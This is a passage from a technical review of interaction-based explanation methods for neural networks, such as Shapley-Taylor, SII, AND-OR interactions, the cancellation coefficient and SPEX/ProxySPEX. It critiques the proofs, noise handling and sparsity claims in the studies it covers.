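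Archipelago takes the opposite approach and merges pairs into larger groups. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, measure each pair's interaction in only two contexts, with all other features present and with all of them masked, and average the squares. They join pairs that share a feature until no groups overlap. Each group S then gets the score v(S) − v(none). The number of network runs grows with the square of the number of features.

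In the example, the strengths are 2.5 for AB and 4.5 for both AC and BC, so the three pairs merge into one group, ABC, with a score of 4. The grouping is correct, but it hides all the interactions within the group. The score also measures the features' combined effect on the output rather than their interaction effect. Tsang and colleagues point out that in a negative review, Shapley-Taylor gives "bad" and "awful" a positive interaction because the words are redundant, whereas Archipelago gives the pair a negative score because together they lower the output.

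Two contexts are enough only if, as Tsang and colleagues explicitly assume, mixtures of masked and unmasked features create no special interactions among more than three features. A single ReLU unit can violate this assumption, such as one with four input features that outputs max(0, number present − 2). Its output is 0 for up to two features, 1 for three and 2 for all four. A pair's interaction is 0 with no other feature present, 1 with one other, and 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 with both others. Archipelago checks only the first and last cases, so it finds no interactions and gives each feature a score of zero, even though the output with all four present is 2.

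### The three-way XOR test

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (June 2026), Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argue that the problem is using a single signed number for each pair, because that number cannot separate what a feature contributes uniquely, redundantly and synergistically. They prove a theorem about XOR with three binary inputs, which returns 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each masked input is set to 0 or 1 at random, so the average output is ½ unless all three inputs are known. The only interaction effect is therefore three-way, and it is +½ when the output is 1 and −½ when the output is 0.

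The theorem divides the indices into two kinds. "Faithful" indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero and so erase the effect. "Projective" indices, including SII and k-SII at order 2, give each pair ¼ or −¼. The proof relies on the claim that the pair scores of faithful indices depend only on the pair's own effect, not on higher-order effects.

This disagrees with the definitions above. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third of the three-way effect, which is ±1/6, and Faith-Shap gives it half, which is ±1/4, the same as SII. Dhamdhere and colleagues say that the highest-order scores absorb the effects of larger groups of features. The zeros are correct only if the indices are calculated up to order 3, where k-SII also gives zeros, as the theorem states. At that order, the indices also report the three-way effect of ±½ in full, so nothing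 is lost. The theorem therefore shows a limit of stopping at pairs, not of signed scores in general. Aghilar and colleagues caution that their result concerns this one function and is not a universal impossibility.

They also trained small networks on the XOR task, with a fourth input that had no effect, and compared the pair scores with their own measure. The ratio they report has the sizes of their uniqueness, synergy and redundancy values added together on top, and the size of the pair score underneath:

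| Index | Three-way XOR | XOR combined with AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 319.51 | 102.55 |
| Faith-Shap | 411.88 | 110.68 |
| SII | 411.14 | 110.66 |
| k-SII | 411.14 | 110.66 |

Aghilar and colleagues present these ratios as a measure of how much more signal their method recovers. But the theorem's values give a ratio of only 2 for SII, since the synergy is ½ and the pair score is ¼. Something else must make the pair scores so small. The average may include pairs with the unused fourth input, whose scores should be close to zero, or positive and negative scores for different inputs may cancel before the division. In either case, the ratio of 411 does not measure how much an index understates a real interaction. The ratios for Faith-Shap and SII are also nearly identical. This fits the order-2 formulas but not the theorem, which gives a pair score of zero for Faith-Shap and ¼ for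 SII. Shapley-Taylor's lower ratio fits neither the formulas nor the theorem.

### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

The proposed alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each feature three numbers. It measures how much adding the feature reduces the prediction error in each context:

- *Uniqueness* is the smallest reduction in any context.
- *Redundancy* is the reduction with no other feature present, minus the smallest.
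- *Synergy* is the largest reduction, minus the reduction with no other feature present.

Each XOR input gets 0, 0 and ½. If we apply the same rule to the example's output instead of a prediction error, A gets −1, 2 and 1, B gets 0, 2 and 1, and C gets 0, 0 and 3. The −1 shows that A lowers the output in some context, which neither its Shapley value nor its order-2 scores show. C no longer has a misleading negative score.

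However, the three numbers do not show the order of an interaction. In a network that computes AB + AC + BC, each feature contributes 0 alone and 2 when it is added last. The same is true in a network that computes 2ABC, so every feature gets 0, 0 and 2 in both. The method's separate pair scores, which take the largest interaction in any context, do differ, at 1 for the first network and 2 for the second. The three numbers also do not add up to the output, and because they are extremes, a single unusual masked input can determine them.

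The experiments support parts of the method. On simulated data with eight features in known roles, its uniqueness scores correlated with the true roles at 0.98, and its synergy scores for pairs did so at 0.91. For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs, so the test does not show that the method can separate redundancy from uniqueness and synergy.

Aghilar and colleagues also applied it to ten attention heads, components that move information between words, in the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Average synergy was higher than average redundancy in both groups of heads they had named, at 0.27 against 0.17 in one and 0.20 against 0.04 in the other. These averages contradict the researchers' report that, as they had expected, heads with the same role were mostly redundant with one another.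 Head 10.0 made the result worse by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten left intact, but improved it by 0.78 in its best context. A score for that head alone would not show how much it can contribute alongside others.

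## How much positive and negative effects offset each other in trained networks

The functions in the earlier examples were built to show cancellation, so we can't infer from them how common it is in networks trained on real tasks. Researchers can measure it by adding up a network's positive and negative interaction effects separately and comparing the totals. Most such measurements come from the Shanghai group.

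### The cancellation coefficient

For the interactions of order k, let pos(k) be the sum of the positive effects and neg(k) the sum of the negative ones without their minus signs. The net effect of that order is pos(k) − neg(k), and its absolute effect is pos(k) + neg(k). Zhang and colleagues used these two totals in their 2025 study of low-layer parameters to follow networks through training, and found that large, offsetting effects at high orders mostly appear once a network overfits. The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues combines the totals into a single number for each input, the cancellation coefficient:

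η = Σ |pos(k) − neg(k)| / Σ [pos(k) + neg(k)], with both sums over all orders k

The study uses the AND-OR model, so it calculates net effects separately for AND and OR interactions of each order. The coefficient is 1 if all effects of the same type and order have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely at every order.

The language models were versions of Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, tested on 100 sentences. The image networks were VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

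| | Language models | Image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coefficient | 0.376 | 0.247 |
| Inputs with a coefficient above 0.1 | 96.6% | 86.9% |
| Absolute effect that cancels within its order (1 − mean) | 62% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues call this limited cancellation. They use the coefficient in an upper bound on the number of strong interactions, and the bound becomes useless only if the coefficient is close to zero. But 62% cancellation is a lot for someone reading an explanation. If all effects had the same order, a coefficient of 0.376 would mean that 69% of the absolute effect was positive and 31% negative, or the reverse. A coefficient of 0.247 would mean a split of 62% to 38%, and a coefficient of 0.1, which counts as acceptable in the table, would mean 55% to 45%.

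### What the coefficient misses

The coefficient ignores cancellation between orders. The three-feature example, v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC, has net effects of 3, −2 and 3 at orders 1, 2 and 3. No order contains effects of both signs, so the coefficient is 1, although the absolute effects total 8 and the output is only 4. The other two ways of writing the same function also have a coefficient of 1:

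| Model | Sum of absolute effects | Coefficient | Output divided by absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| OR only | 18 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The ratio in the last column includes all cancellation and cannot exceed the coefficient. In the language models, the change in output from the fully masked to the full input is therefore at most about 38% of the absolute effects on average, and could be much less.

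The coefficient also doesn't show whether attributions are misleading. With C masked, the example becomes A + 2B − 2AB, which still has a coefficient of 1, but A's Shapley value is zero even though A affects the output. The function A − B has a coefficient of 0, but its attributions of 1 and −1 describe it perfectly. A low coefficient may mean only that some words support the prediction and others count against it, which a list of attributions shows.

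A better measure for this purpose would divide each feature's Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values of its shares of interaction effects. With C masked, this gives 0/2 for A and 1/3 for B. It needs only the effects that researchers have already computed, and it would show directly how often a feature with large effects receives a small score.

### Opposing effects created by the AND formula

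Some opposing effects come from the way we write the function. In the earlier sky example, one OR interaction among ten blue patches became 1,023 AND interactions, although no patch ever lowers the output. Sets with an odd number of patches have an effect of +1, and sets with an even number have an effect of −1. When all ten patches are present, the single patches add 10, the pairs subtract 45, the groups of three add 120, and so on. The positive effects total 512 and the negative effects 511, which leaves the correct output of 1.

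All of this cancellation is between orders, so the coefficient for the OR function is 1. It falls only when an OR is combined with other effects. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, give a function that shows this:

f = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅)

This version has four positive effects and a coefficient of 1. Replacing the last term with x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ gives six effects, and the negative pair effect partly offsets the two positive ones. The coefficient falls to 4/6, or 0.67, although the function is the same.

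Saturation has a similar effect. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), also from the Shanghai group, examines a network that estimates which player is ahead. It shows that when the network's output levels off, an explanation that uses only AND interactions contains high-order effects that grow with the order.

Measurements from outside the group show how much one OR term can matter. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied language models that search for information before answering questions. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their "features" were four parts of the task: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the search query and giving the answer. Either version of the model could do each part, giving 16 combinations, and the researchers calculated I(S) from their accuracies.

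For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on one set of questions, training raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points. The effects add up as follows:

| Order | Total effect, in points | After separating one OR effect of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +34.6 | +18.2 |
| 2 | −28.9 | −4.3 |
| 3 | +17.9 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −4.1 | 0 |
| OR of all four parts | | +4.1 |
| Net | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 85.5 | 41.3 |

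The effects within each order all have the same sign, so the coefficient is 1, although the net gain is just 23% of the sum of absolute effects. The signs alternate from one order to the next, as they do in an OR. If we assume that handing any one of the four parts to the trained model brings the same 4.1 points, and that handing over more parts does not increase this benefit, the sum of absolute effects falls by half. We chose 4.1 to remove the four-way term, so the second column is an illustration, not a finding of the study. But it fits Chandradevan and colleagues' explanation that the trained parts overlap. They also warn that a positive three-way effect may only offset negative pair effects and need not mean that the three parts work well together.

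The August 2026 study reduces this problem by searching for the AND-OR split with the smallest sum of absolute effects, a method introduced in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023). The change in output is the same for every split, so the split with the smallest sum also has the least overall cancellation. If the search finds this split, no other split can reduce the cancellation that remains.

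The search probably does not always succeed. Chen and colleagues ran it twice on the same sentence and the same BERT network, with different starting values. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions from each run were the same. Two solutions can have almost equal sums of absolute effects and still contain different interactions, so researchers should at least report the coefficient for several starting values.

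The amount of cancellation one reports also depends on how finely one divides a network. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) at Stanford found this independently of the Shanghai group in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, which divides a network's output among the internal paths from input to output. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they picked a unit that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The positive and negative contributions of its 16,384 paths to the output were large and nearly equal. When the researchers added up the paths through each later unit, the totals of both signs shrank while the net effect stayed the same. They had chosen the unit because it was active but had little effect, so the example shows that cancellation inside a trained network can be real,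 but not how common it is.

### How noise produces opposing effects

Small random differences in the outputs can also look like opposing evidence. Chen and colleagues prove that, for both AND and OR interactions, independent noise with variance s² in each output becomes noise with variance 2^|S| × s² in I(S). The standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, with each additional feature in S.

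Geneticists face the same problem when they measure how mutations act in combination. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (2016) simulated 14 mutations that had no effect and added noise to the measurements. The spread of the calculated interactions grew by the predicted factor with each order.

The number of sets makes this worse. Suppose a network has ten features, its output rises by 1 from the fully masked to the full input, and each output has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If there are no real interactions, the AND formula still gives these totals on average:

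| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation of one effect | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.020 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.040 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.080 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.160 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.320 | 0.3 |
| All ten orders | 1,023 | | 54 |

Noise of 1% produces effects whose absolute values add up to 54 times the change in output. About half of these effects are positive and half are negative. Most of the total comes from middle orders, where there are many sets of features.

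For ten features and the AND formula, pure noise has a coefficient of about 0.5. This is well above zero because effects of the same order share many outputs, so their errors are correlated. For instance, the noise in v(none) enters all 45 pair effects with the same sign. The values for trained networks, 0.376 and 0.247, are both lower than 0.5. The comparison is only rough because they come from a different fitting procedure, but it shows that a coefficient well above zero does not rule out noise. Running the same procedure on simulated noise would give a proper reference value.

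Trained networks usually give the same output for the same input, so the source of the noise is not obvious. The Go study attributes it to small variations in the data, such as differences in texture or shape. Noise can also come from the way a model runs. Chandradevan and colleagues report that accuracy varied by about one point between runs. If we take one point as the standard deviation of accuracy, the standard deviation is 2 points for a pair effect, 2.8 for a three-way effect and 4 for the four-way effect. The measured four-way effect of −4.1 could easily be noise, while the strongest pair effect, −8.9, probably is not.

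Evidence on real networks is less clear than the formula. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), from the Shanghai group, added small random noise to the inputs of trained networks and found that the variance of the effects grew roughly exponentially with the order. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), from the same group, concludes that noise does not explain why high-order interactions are unstable, because the ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order. But its formula for this ratio compares the interaction patterns before and after the noise, not the effects I(S), so this result does not contradict the growth in variance.

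The group's usual remedy is to let the fitted model miss each output by a small amount. Chen and colleagues allow 2% of the change in output, the August 2026 study uses a similar tolerance, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also removes a small noise term because it influences high-order interactions. This should remove most of the false effects in the table above, but it can also remove real ones. If a network's output contains a parity pattern that shifts every output up or down by 0.02, the AND effect of all ten features is 0.02 × 1,024, or about 20, and a tolerance of 2% erases it. The size of a high-order effect therefore depends on differences in output that are too small to matter for any prediction.

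### How to recognize real opposing evidence

If a network always returns the same output for the same input, masking the same features again can't reveal noise. Measuring noise requires changing something that should not matter, such as adding a little noise to the input or drawing new replacement values for the masked features. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (2017) describes a strict check for noise in genetic data. The researchers corrected for the scale of the measurements, estimated the uncertainty of every interaction from the measurement errors, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of interactions tested. Every data set still had at least one significant interaction among four or more mutations. The high-order effects were both positive and negative, and were often as strong as the pair effects. This is good evidence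 that opposing high-order effects can survive a careful check for noise, although it comes from genes rather than neural networks.

Changing the baseline tests whether an effect depends on one particular stand-in for missing features. An effect that keeps its sign across several plausible baselines is more convincing, but a sign change doesn't prove an error. Even the interaction in a simple product can change sign when a baseline value moves from below the actual value to above it. This test does not detect the OR problem, because an OR written with AND terms has the same alternating signs under any baseline that counts as "absent". Detecting that problem requires fitting OR interactions as well and checking whether the opposing effects disappear.

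In the August 2026 study, the researchers trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of an image data set. Strong interactions with the same sign in both networks accounted for 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect. Negative effects are therefore more often specific to one network, so counting only the shared effects would reduce the cancellation. Applying these percentages to the earlier 62% to 38% split raises the coefficient from 0.247 to about 0.38, so more than 60% of the remaining effect would still cancel.

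When two networks share an interaction, noise is an unlikely explanation, but two networks that have both learned an OR will also agree on all its AND terms. Chen and colleagues' method for finding shared interactions also fits both networks together and favours solutions in which they agree. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In the 2025 study, networks with similar accuracy had offsetting high-order effects on largely different inputs, so an effect that appears in only one network may still be part of how that network makes its decisions.

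The most direct test is to check whether a feature raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others, which doesn't require computing interaction effects. A feature that does both provides evidence in both directions, whether we write the function with ANDs, ORs or parity terms. An OR with a positive effect never produces such a reversal, because adding a feature cannot lower its output. Noise is also much less of a problem, since a marginal contribution is the difference between two outputs and its noise has a variance of 2s² however many features are present. In the ten-feature example with noise of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.014 in every context, compared with 0.32 for the interaction of all ten. We would still have to allow for the number of contexts tested, as the geneticists did, but a feature that moves the output by +0.2 in some contexts and −0.2 in others would stand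 out.

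## Whether a small number of interactions reproduces a network's outputs

AND effects can match any function exactly, so an exact match is no evidence about a network. A match using only a short (sparse) list of effects would be informative, because most functions have no such list. The Shanghai group reports sparse interactions in many kinds of trained networks and has tried to prove why they occur. Researchers at the University of California have tested a related claim on much longer inputs.

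### How the sparse fit works

In the August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues look for the AND-OR model with the smallest sum of absolute effects that stays close to the network on every masked input:

minimize Σ ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| ), subject to |h(S) − v(S)| ≤ ε for every set S

Here h(S) is the AND-OR model's output when the features in S are unmasked. The tolerance ε is 2% of the change in output between the fully masked and the full input, averaged over inputs.

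Minimizing absolute values favours short lists, unlike the more common method of minimizing squares. Take a network that detects the sky from either of two blue patches, P and Q. A single OR effect of 1 describes it exactly. So does this mixture:

¾(P or Q) + ¼P + ¼Q − ¼PQ

The squares of the coefficients add up to 0.75 for the mixture and 1 for the single OR effect, so a fit that minimized squares would produce the mixture. But the absolute values add up to 1.5 for the mixture and 1 for the OR effect, so the sparse fit gives the OR effect, which is the shorter description.

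The tolerance removes small effects and shrinks the rest. If one feature raises the output by 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, the fit can reduce that effect to 0.98.

### Counts and accuracy in the August 2026 study

The study covers three kinds of network:

| Networks | Inputs | Features | Candidate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16; ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per category | 10 blocks | 2,048 |
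| Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 | 100 sentences | 10 words or phrases | 2,048 |
| PointNet | 100 point clouds of motorbikes | 9 parts | 1,024 |

Zhang and colleagues call an interaction salient if its absolute effect exceeds ε. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks. Larger and smaller models had similar numbers, which they take as evidence that sparsity does not come from model size.

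Comparing the lists with 2,048 candidates makes them look shorter than they are. AND effects alone can describe any function of ten features, so at least half of the candidates are always unnecessary. As a share of the 1,023 AND effects, the highest average is about 8% instead of 4%.

A low count also does not show that the remaining effects can be ignored. Every interaction is active on the full input, so many small effects could add up to a large one. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input and compared the shortened model with the network on all masked inputs. They added a constant to each shortened model to correct for the average contribution of the dropped effects. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the model reproduces:

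R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the input's average output)

R² averaged 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across networks.

If a network's 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, the best 100 of its Fourier terms would reproduce about 43% of the variation. AND-OR terms offer more choice and might reproduce somewhat more, but nothing close to 99.7%, so the networks must have structure that a short list of terms can capture. However, in *SPEX*, a model with one score per word and no interactions reached an R² of 0.84 for film reviews of 8 to 15 words. That experiment used a different network, but it suggests that interactions may account for only a modest part of the 99.7%.

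R² also gives little weight to the original input, which matters most. It is only one of the 1,024 masked inputs, and about two thirds of them have four, five or six features unmasked. The shortened model could miss the output on the original input by 1.75 standard deviations and still have an R² of 0.997. Reporting the error on that input would show whether this happens. The test also uses the same masked inputs as the fit, so it measures how well the list summarizes known outputs, not how well it predicts new ones.

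### Why interactions might be sparse

The Shanghai group's proofs rely on the average output for each number of unmasked features. Let v̄(m) be the average over all masked inputs with exactly m features unmasked, and let A(k) be the sum of all effects of order k. Then

v̄(m) = v(none) + Σ [ (m choose k) / (n choose k) ] × A(k), over all orders k from 1 to m

The fraction is the share of these masked inputs in which a given set of k features is completely unmasked. In the example v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC, the totals for orders 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −2 and 3. With two features unmasked, the formula gives ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × (−2) = 4/3, which is also the average of the three outputs 1, 1 and 2. The averages with zero, one, two and three features unmasked are 0, 1, 4/3 and 4.

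The averages and the order totals therefore determine each other. If the averages rise steadily, the totals cannot be very large, which limits the number of strong interactions as long as positive and negative effects do not cancel too much.

In their 2023 proof, Ren and colleagues assume three things about the network and the input:

- *No very high orders.* All interactions above some order lower than n are zero. For a smooth network, this follows if all derivatives above that order are zero.
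- *Rising confidence.* The average output never falls as more features are unmasked.
- *No collapse under masking.* If u(m) is the average rise in output with m features unmasked, then u(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × u(m) for every smaller number m′, where p is a positive constant.

Unmasking half of the features must give at least half of the full rise in output when p = 1, and at least a quarter when p = 2. The three-feature example needs a p of about 2.7, because unmasking two of the three features gives on average only a third of the full rise.

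Under these conditions, each order total grows no faster than about n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the totals themselves. The number of possible interactions of order k grows roughly as n^k, which is much faster when k is well above p. The number of strong interactions of a given order is at most the order total divided by both the salience threshold and the share of the effect that does not cancel.

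The 2026 version drops the first condition, keeps the second and replaces the third with smoothness. The output is scaled so that it starts at 0 and stays below 1, and the step from one average to the next may change only gradually:

|v̄(m + 2) − 2v̄(m + 1) + v̄(m)| ≤ C/n

where C is a constant. The limit on the number of salient interactions is then

U = M / (η × ε)

where η is the cancellation coefficient and ε is the tolerance. M is the smallest sum of absolute order totals, for AND and OR effects together, that can reproduce the averages to within ε. Dividing M by η gives the sum of all absolute effects. At most 1/ε effects larger than ε can fit into each unit of that sum. Strictly, this applies to an AND-OR model whose order totals reach the minimum M, with η measured in that same model.

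M cannot be much smaller than the change in output. If both are 1, the limit is 133 interactions for language models, whose average η is 0.376, and 202 for image networks, whose average η is 0.247. The counts of 10.2 to 79.1 are well below these limits.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how large M can become. For each choice of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 artificial sequences of averages that meet both criteria and reported the 95th percentile of M. This percentile describes typical sequences under their sampling method, but the averages of real networks may be distributed differently.

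The main weakness of the theory is that both criteria concern only averages. Suppose a network adds up equal individual effects from ten features, so its averages form a straight line. Adding all 210 four-way interactions, half with an effect of +1 and half with −1, would not change the averages. The network would still meet both criteria despite having 210 more strong interactions, which only a small η would reveal. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case, where their limit is much higher.

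Calculating η requires the interaction effects, and anyone who has those can count the strong ones directly. The theory therefore explains why limited cancellation and steady averages go together with sparsity, but the averages alone are not enough to predict sparsity.

The conditions are not necessary for sparsity either. A network that responds only when all ten features are present has a single interaction, but its average output stays at 0 until the last feature is added. The network therefore violates the condition against collapse for every p, and it meets the smoothness condition only if C is at least 10.

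### Where real inputs break the conditions

Ren and colleagues tested their conditions on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering data set, using ten words from each sentence as features. They set the highest permitted order at 9, so the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words. In the 2024 conference version, they report average values of p between 1.11 and 1.18 for the three language models. At p = 1.18, half of the words give at least 44% of the full rise in output.

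Between 10% and 15% of the sentences broke the condition of rising confidence:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average strong interactions in these | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Average strong interactions in the others | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

The sentences that broke the condition had, on average, about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many strong interactions as those that met it, but still fewer than 8% of the 1,024 possible ones. Meeting the condition is therefore associated with sparser interactions but is not required for sparsity. The number of strong interactions also varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the sentences that met the condition had an average of 29.1 strong interactions, with a standard deviation of 52.5.

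For the three models, the theoretical limit averaged 184 to 293 interactions, roughly six to seven times the actual count.

Ren and colleagues attribute the exceptions to language models that have not finished learning from very diverse text. But a network that processes language correctly can also break the condition. In the "not good" example, "good" alone changes the negative score by −2 and "not" alone changes it by 0.5, so one word changes it by −0.75 on average, while both words together raise it by 2. The average falls before it rises because the network handles negation correctly. With ten words, such reversals often average out, but nothing guarantees that they will.

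Zhang and colleagues report that the two newer criteria hold for most inputs in their image, language and point-cloud networks.

Ren and colleagues also list periodic functions, along with parity, random noise and large ORs, as functions whose interactions are not sparse. Suppose the output is the sine of an angle, and each of ten features turns the angle by 90 degrees. The output is always 1, 0 or −1, but 768 of the 1,023 AND effects are nonzero, and the effect of all ten features together is −32. The average output rises and falls repeatedly, so this function does not meet the condition of rising confidence.

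### SPEX: finding interactions in long inputs

An exhaustive calculation is impossible for a text of 1,000 words, which has 2^1000 masked versions. *SPEX* assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large and chooses its masks so that these terms are easy to find. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Sort the terms into groups.* The algorithm assigns each feature a random string of eight bits and uses these strings to generate 2^8 = 256 masked inputs. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every Fourier term of the full network belongs to exactly one of them. If few terms are large, many sums contain only one large term. The algorithm does this with three different random assignments.
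2. *Identify the large terms.* The algorithm repeats the measurements after switching selected features from masked to unmasked and vice versa. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched features, so its sign changes show which features it contains. With features A, B and C switched one at a time, the term for AC changes sign the first and third times but not the second.
3. *Subtract and repeat.* Once it has identified a term, the algorithm subtracts it from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another sum with only one large term, which the algorithm can then identify.
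4. *Build a surrogate.* The sum of the identified terms is a formula that predicts the output for any mask. One can convert it into AND effects, Shapley values or interaction indices.

Switching 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. The algorithm needs only 55 because it chooses the switches according to a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Such codes recover a message even when noise has corrupted part of it. Here the message is the set of features in a term, and the noise comes from the many small terms in the same sum. The researchers chose a code that can recover sets of up to five features, though it tolerates fewer errors for larger sets.

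With these settings, the method takes 16,128 model runs for 8 to 11 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of features, but it is high even for short inputs. An input with 11 features has only 2,048 masked versions, so testing them all would take fewer runs.

The researchers tested the surrogate on 10,000 random masks per input. They used DistilBERT to classify film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions. The HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding up numbers in a paragraph. The table compares the surrogate's R² with the better of two methods that give one score per feature:

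| Input | *SPEX* | One score per feature | Fourier terms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |

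Interactions improve the prediction in every row, most for short HotpotQA passages, where the answer depends on several sentences together. SHAP does much worse than either column, with an R² of −17.31 for the longest reviews. Its scores are designed to add up to the output on the full input, and they can be far off when half the words are missing.

Most of the improvement comes from including some interactions, and the search used by *SPEX* adds little accuracy. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, an index with only single features and pairs reached an R² of 0.90, against 0.93 for *SPEX*. For HotpotQA passages with 32 to 63 sentences, the pair index was slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.57. But the search still works when there are too many pairs to list.

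The results support sparsity less clearly as the inputs get longer. In the longest reviews, the algorithm found an average of 82 terms for more than 1,000 words, which left 29% of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could be many weak effects, or strong effects that the algorithm missed. The test cannot distinguish between these, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

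For long texts, R² mostly measures how well the surrogate predicts the network's response when about half of the words are missing. If each word has an even chance of being masked, about 95% of the masked versions of a 1,000-word text contain between 469 and 531 of the words.

### ProxySPEX: fewer model runs

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by using a pattern they found in the Fourier terms. When a set of features has a strong term, the sets with one feature fewer usually do too. They ran *SPEX* on a sample of film reviews and captioned images until its R² exceeded 0.9, and on average more than 80% of these smaller sets also had terms among the strongest.

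Part of this hierarchy follows from the Fourier expansion, because a single AND or OR produces equally large terms for all non-empty subsets of its features. Any network that relies on a few ANDs and ORs will therefore show a hierarchy, whereas a parity function would not, because it has only one term. So the finding supports the idea that AND and OR interactions describe these networks reasonably well.

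The method uses the hierarchy as follows:

1. Draw random masks and run the model on each masked input.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. These are small decision trees trained one after another, each on the errors that the earlier ones left. A tree reaches a large set of features by splitting on one feature at a time, so it learns hierarchical interactions easily.
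3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms. If a tree makes a single split and predicts L on one side and R on the other, its constant term is (L + R)/2 and its term for the split feature is (L − R)/2. The same rule works upwards from the lowest splits of a larger tree. A tree with at most d splits from top to bottom has no term above degree d.
4. Keep the strongest terms, and refit their sizes to the model's outputs if this improves the predictions on masks left out of the fit.

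About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues report that the method matched the R² of *SPEX* with about a tenth of the model runs. They say *SPEX* needed about 20,000 runs for 100 features, so a tenth would be about 2,000. Total time fell by less, to about a third of that for *SPEX* on film reviews and a fifth on captioned images, partly because training the trees also takes time.

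Across film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear fit with one score per feature that penalizes the sum of absolute scores. As the number of masks increased, ProxySPEX continued to improve after LASSO had stopped. A model with one score per feature cannot represent interactions, however many outputs it is fitted to.

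The trees performed poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-feature terms, with no terms for smaller subsets of those features. ProxySPEX can therefore miss an isolated interaction among many features, so finding none is only weak evidence that the network has none.

### Objections to the sparsity claim

If a method penalizes long lists, a short list is partly a product of the method. But the comparison with random outputs shows that the penalty cannot produce an accurate short list when none exists. The 2023 counts also use only AND effects, which leave no freedom to choose a shorter description, and the three language models still had only about 30 to 50 strong interactions out of 1,024. However, Ren and colleagues counted an interaction as strong if it exceeded 5% of the largest effect, so one very large effect could make many others look negligible.

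The random test masks in the Californian studies provide the strongest reply, because a list that only summarized the masks used to fit it would poorly predict the network's outputs on other masks. Those studies also show that the list's length depends on the representation. *SPEX* found an average of 370 Fourier terms for the shortest reviews, which is hardly sparse at 37% of all possible terms. But a few large AND interactions could produce that many, since a single AND of eight features has 256 Fourier terms. Claims of sparsity therefore need to specify which kind of term they count.

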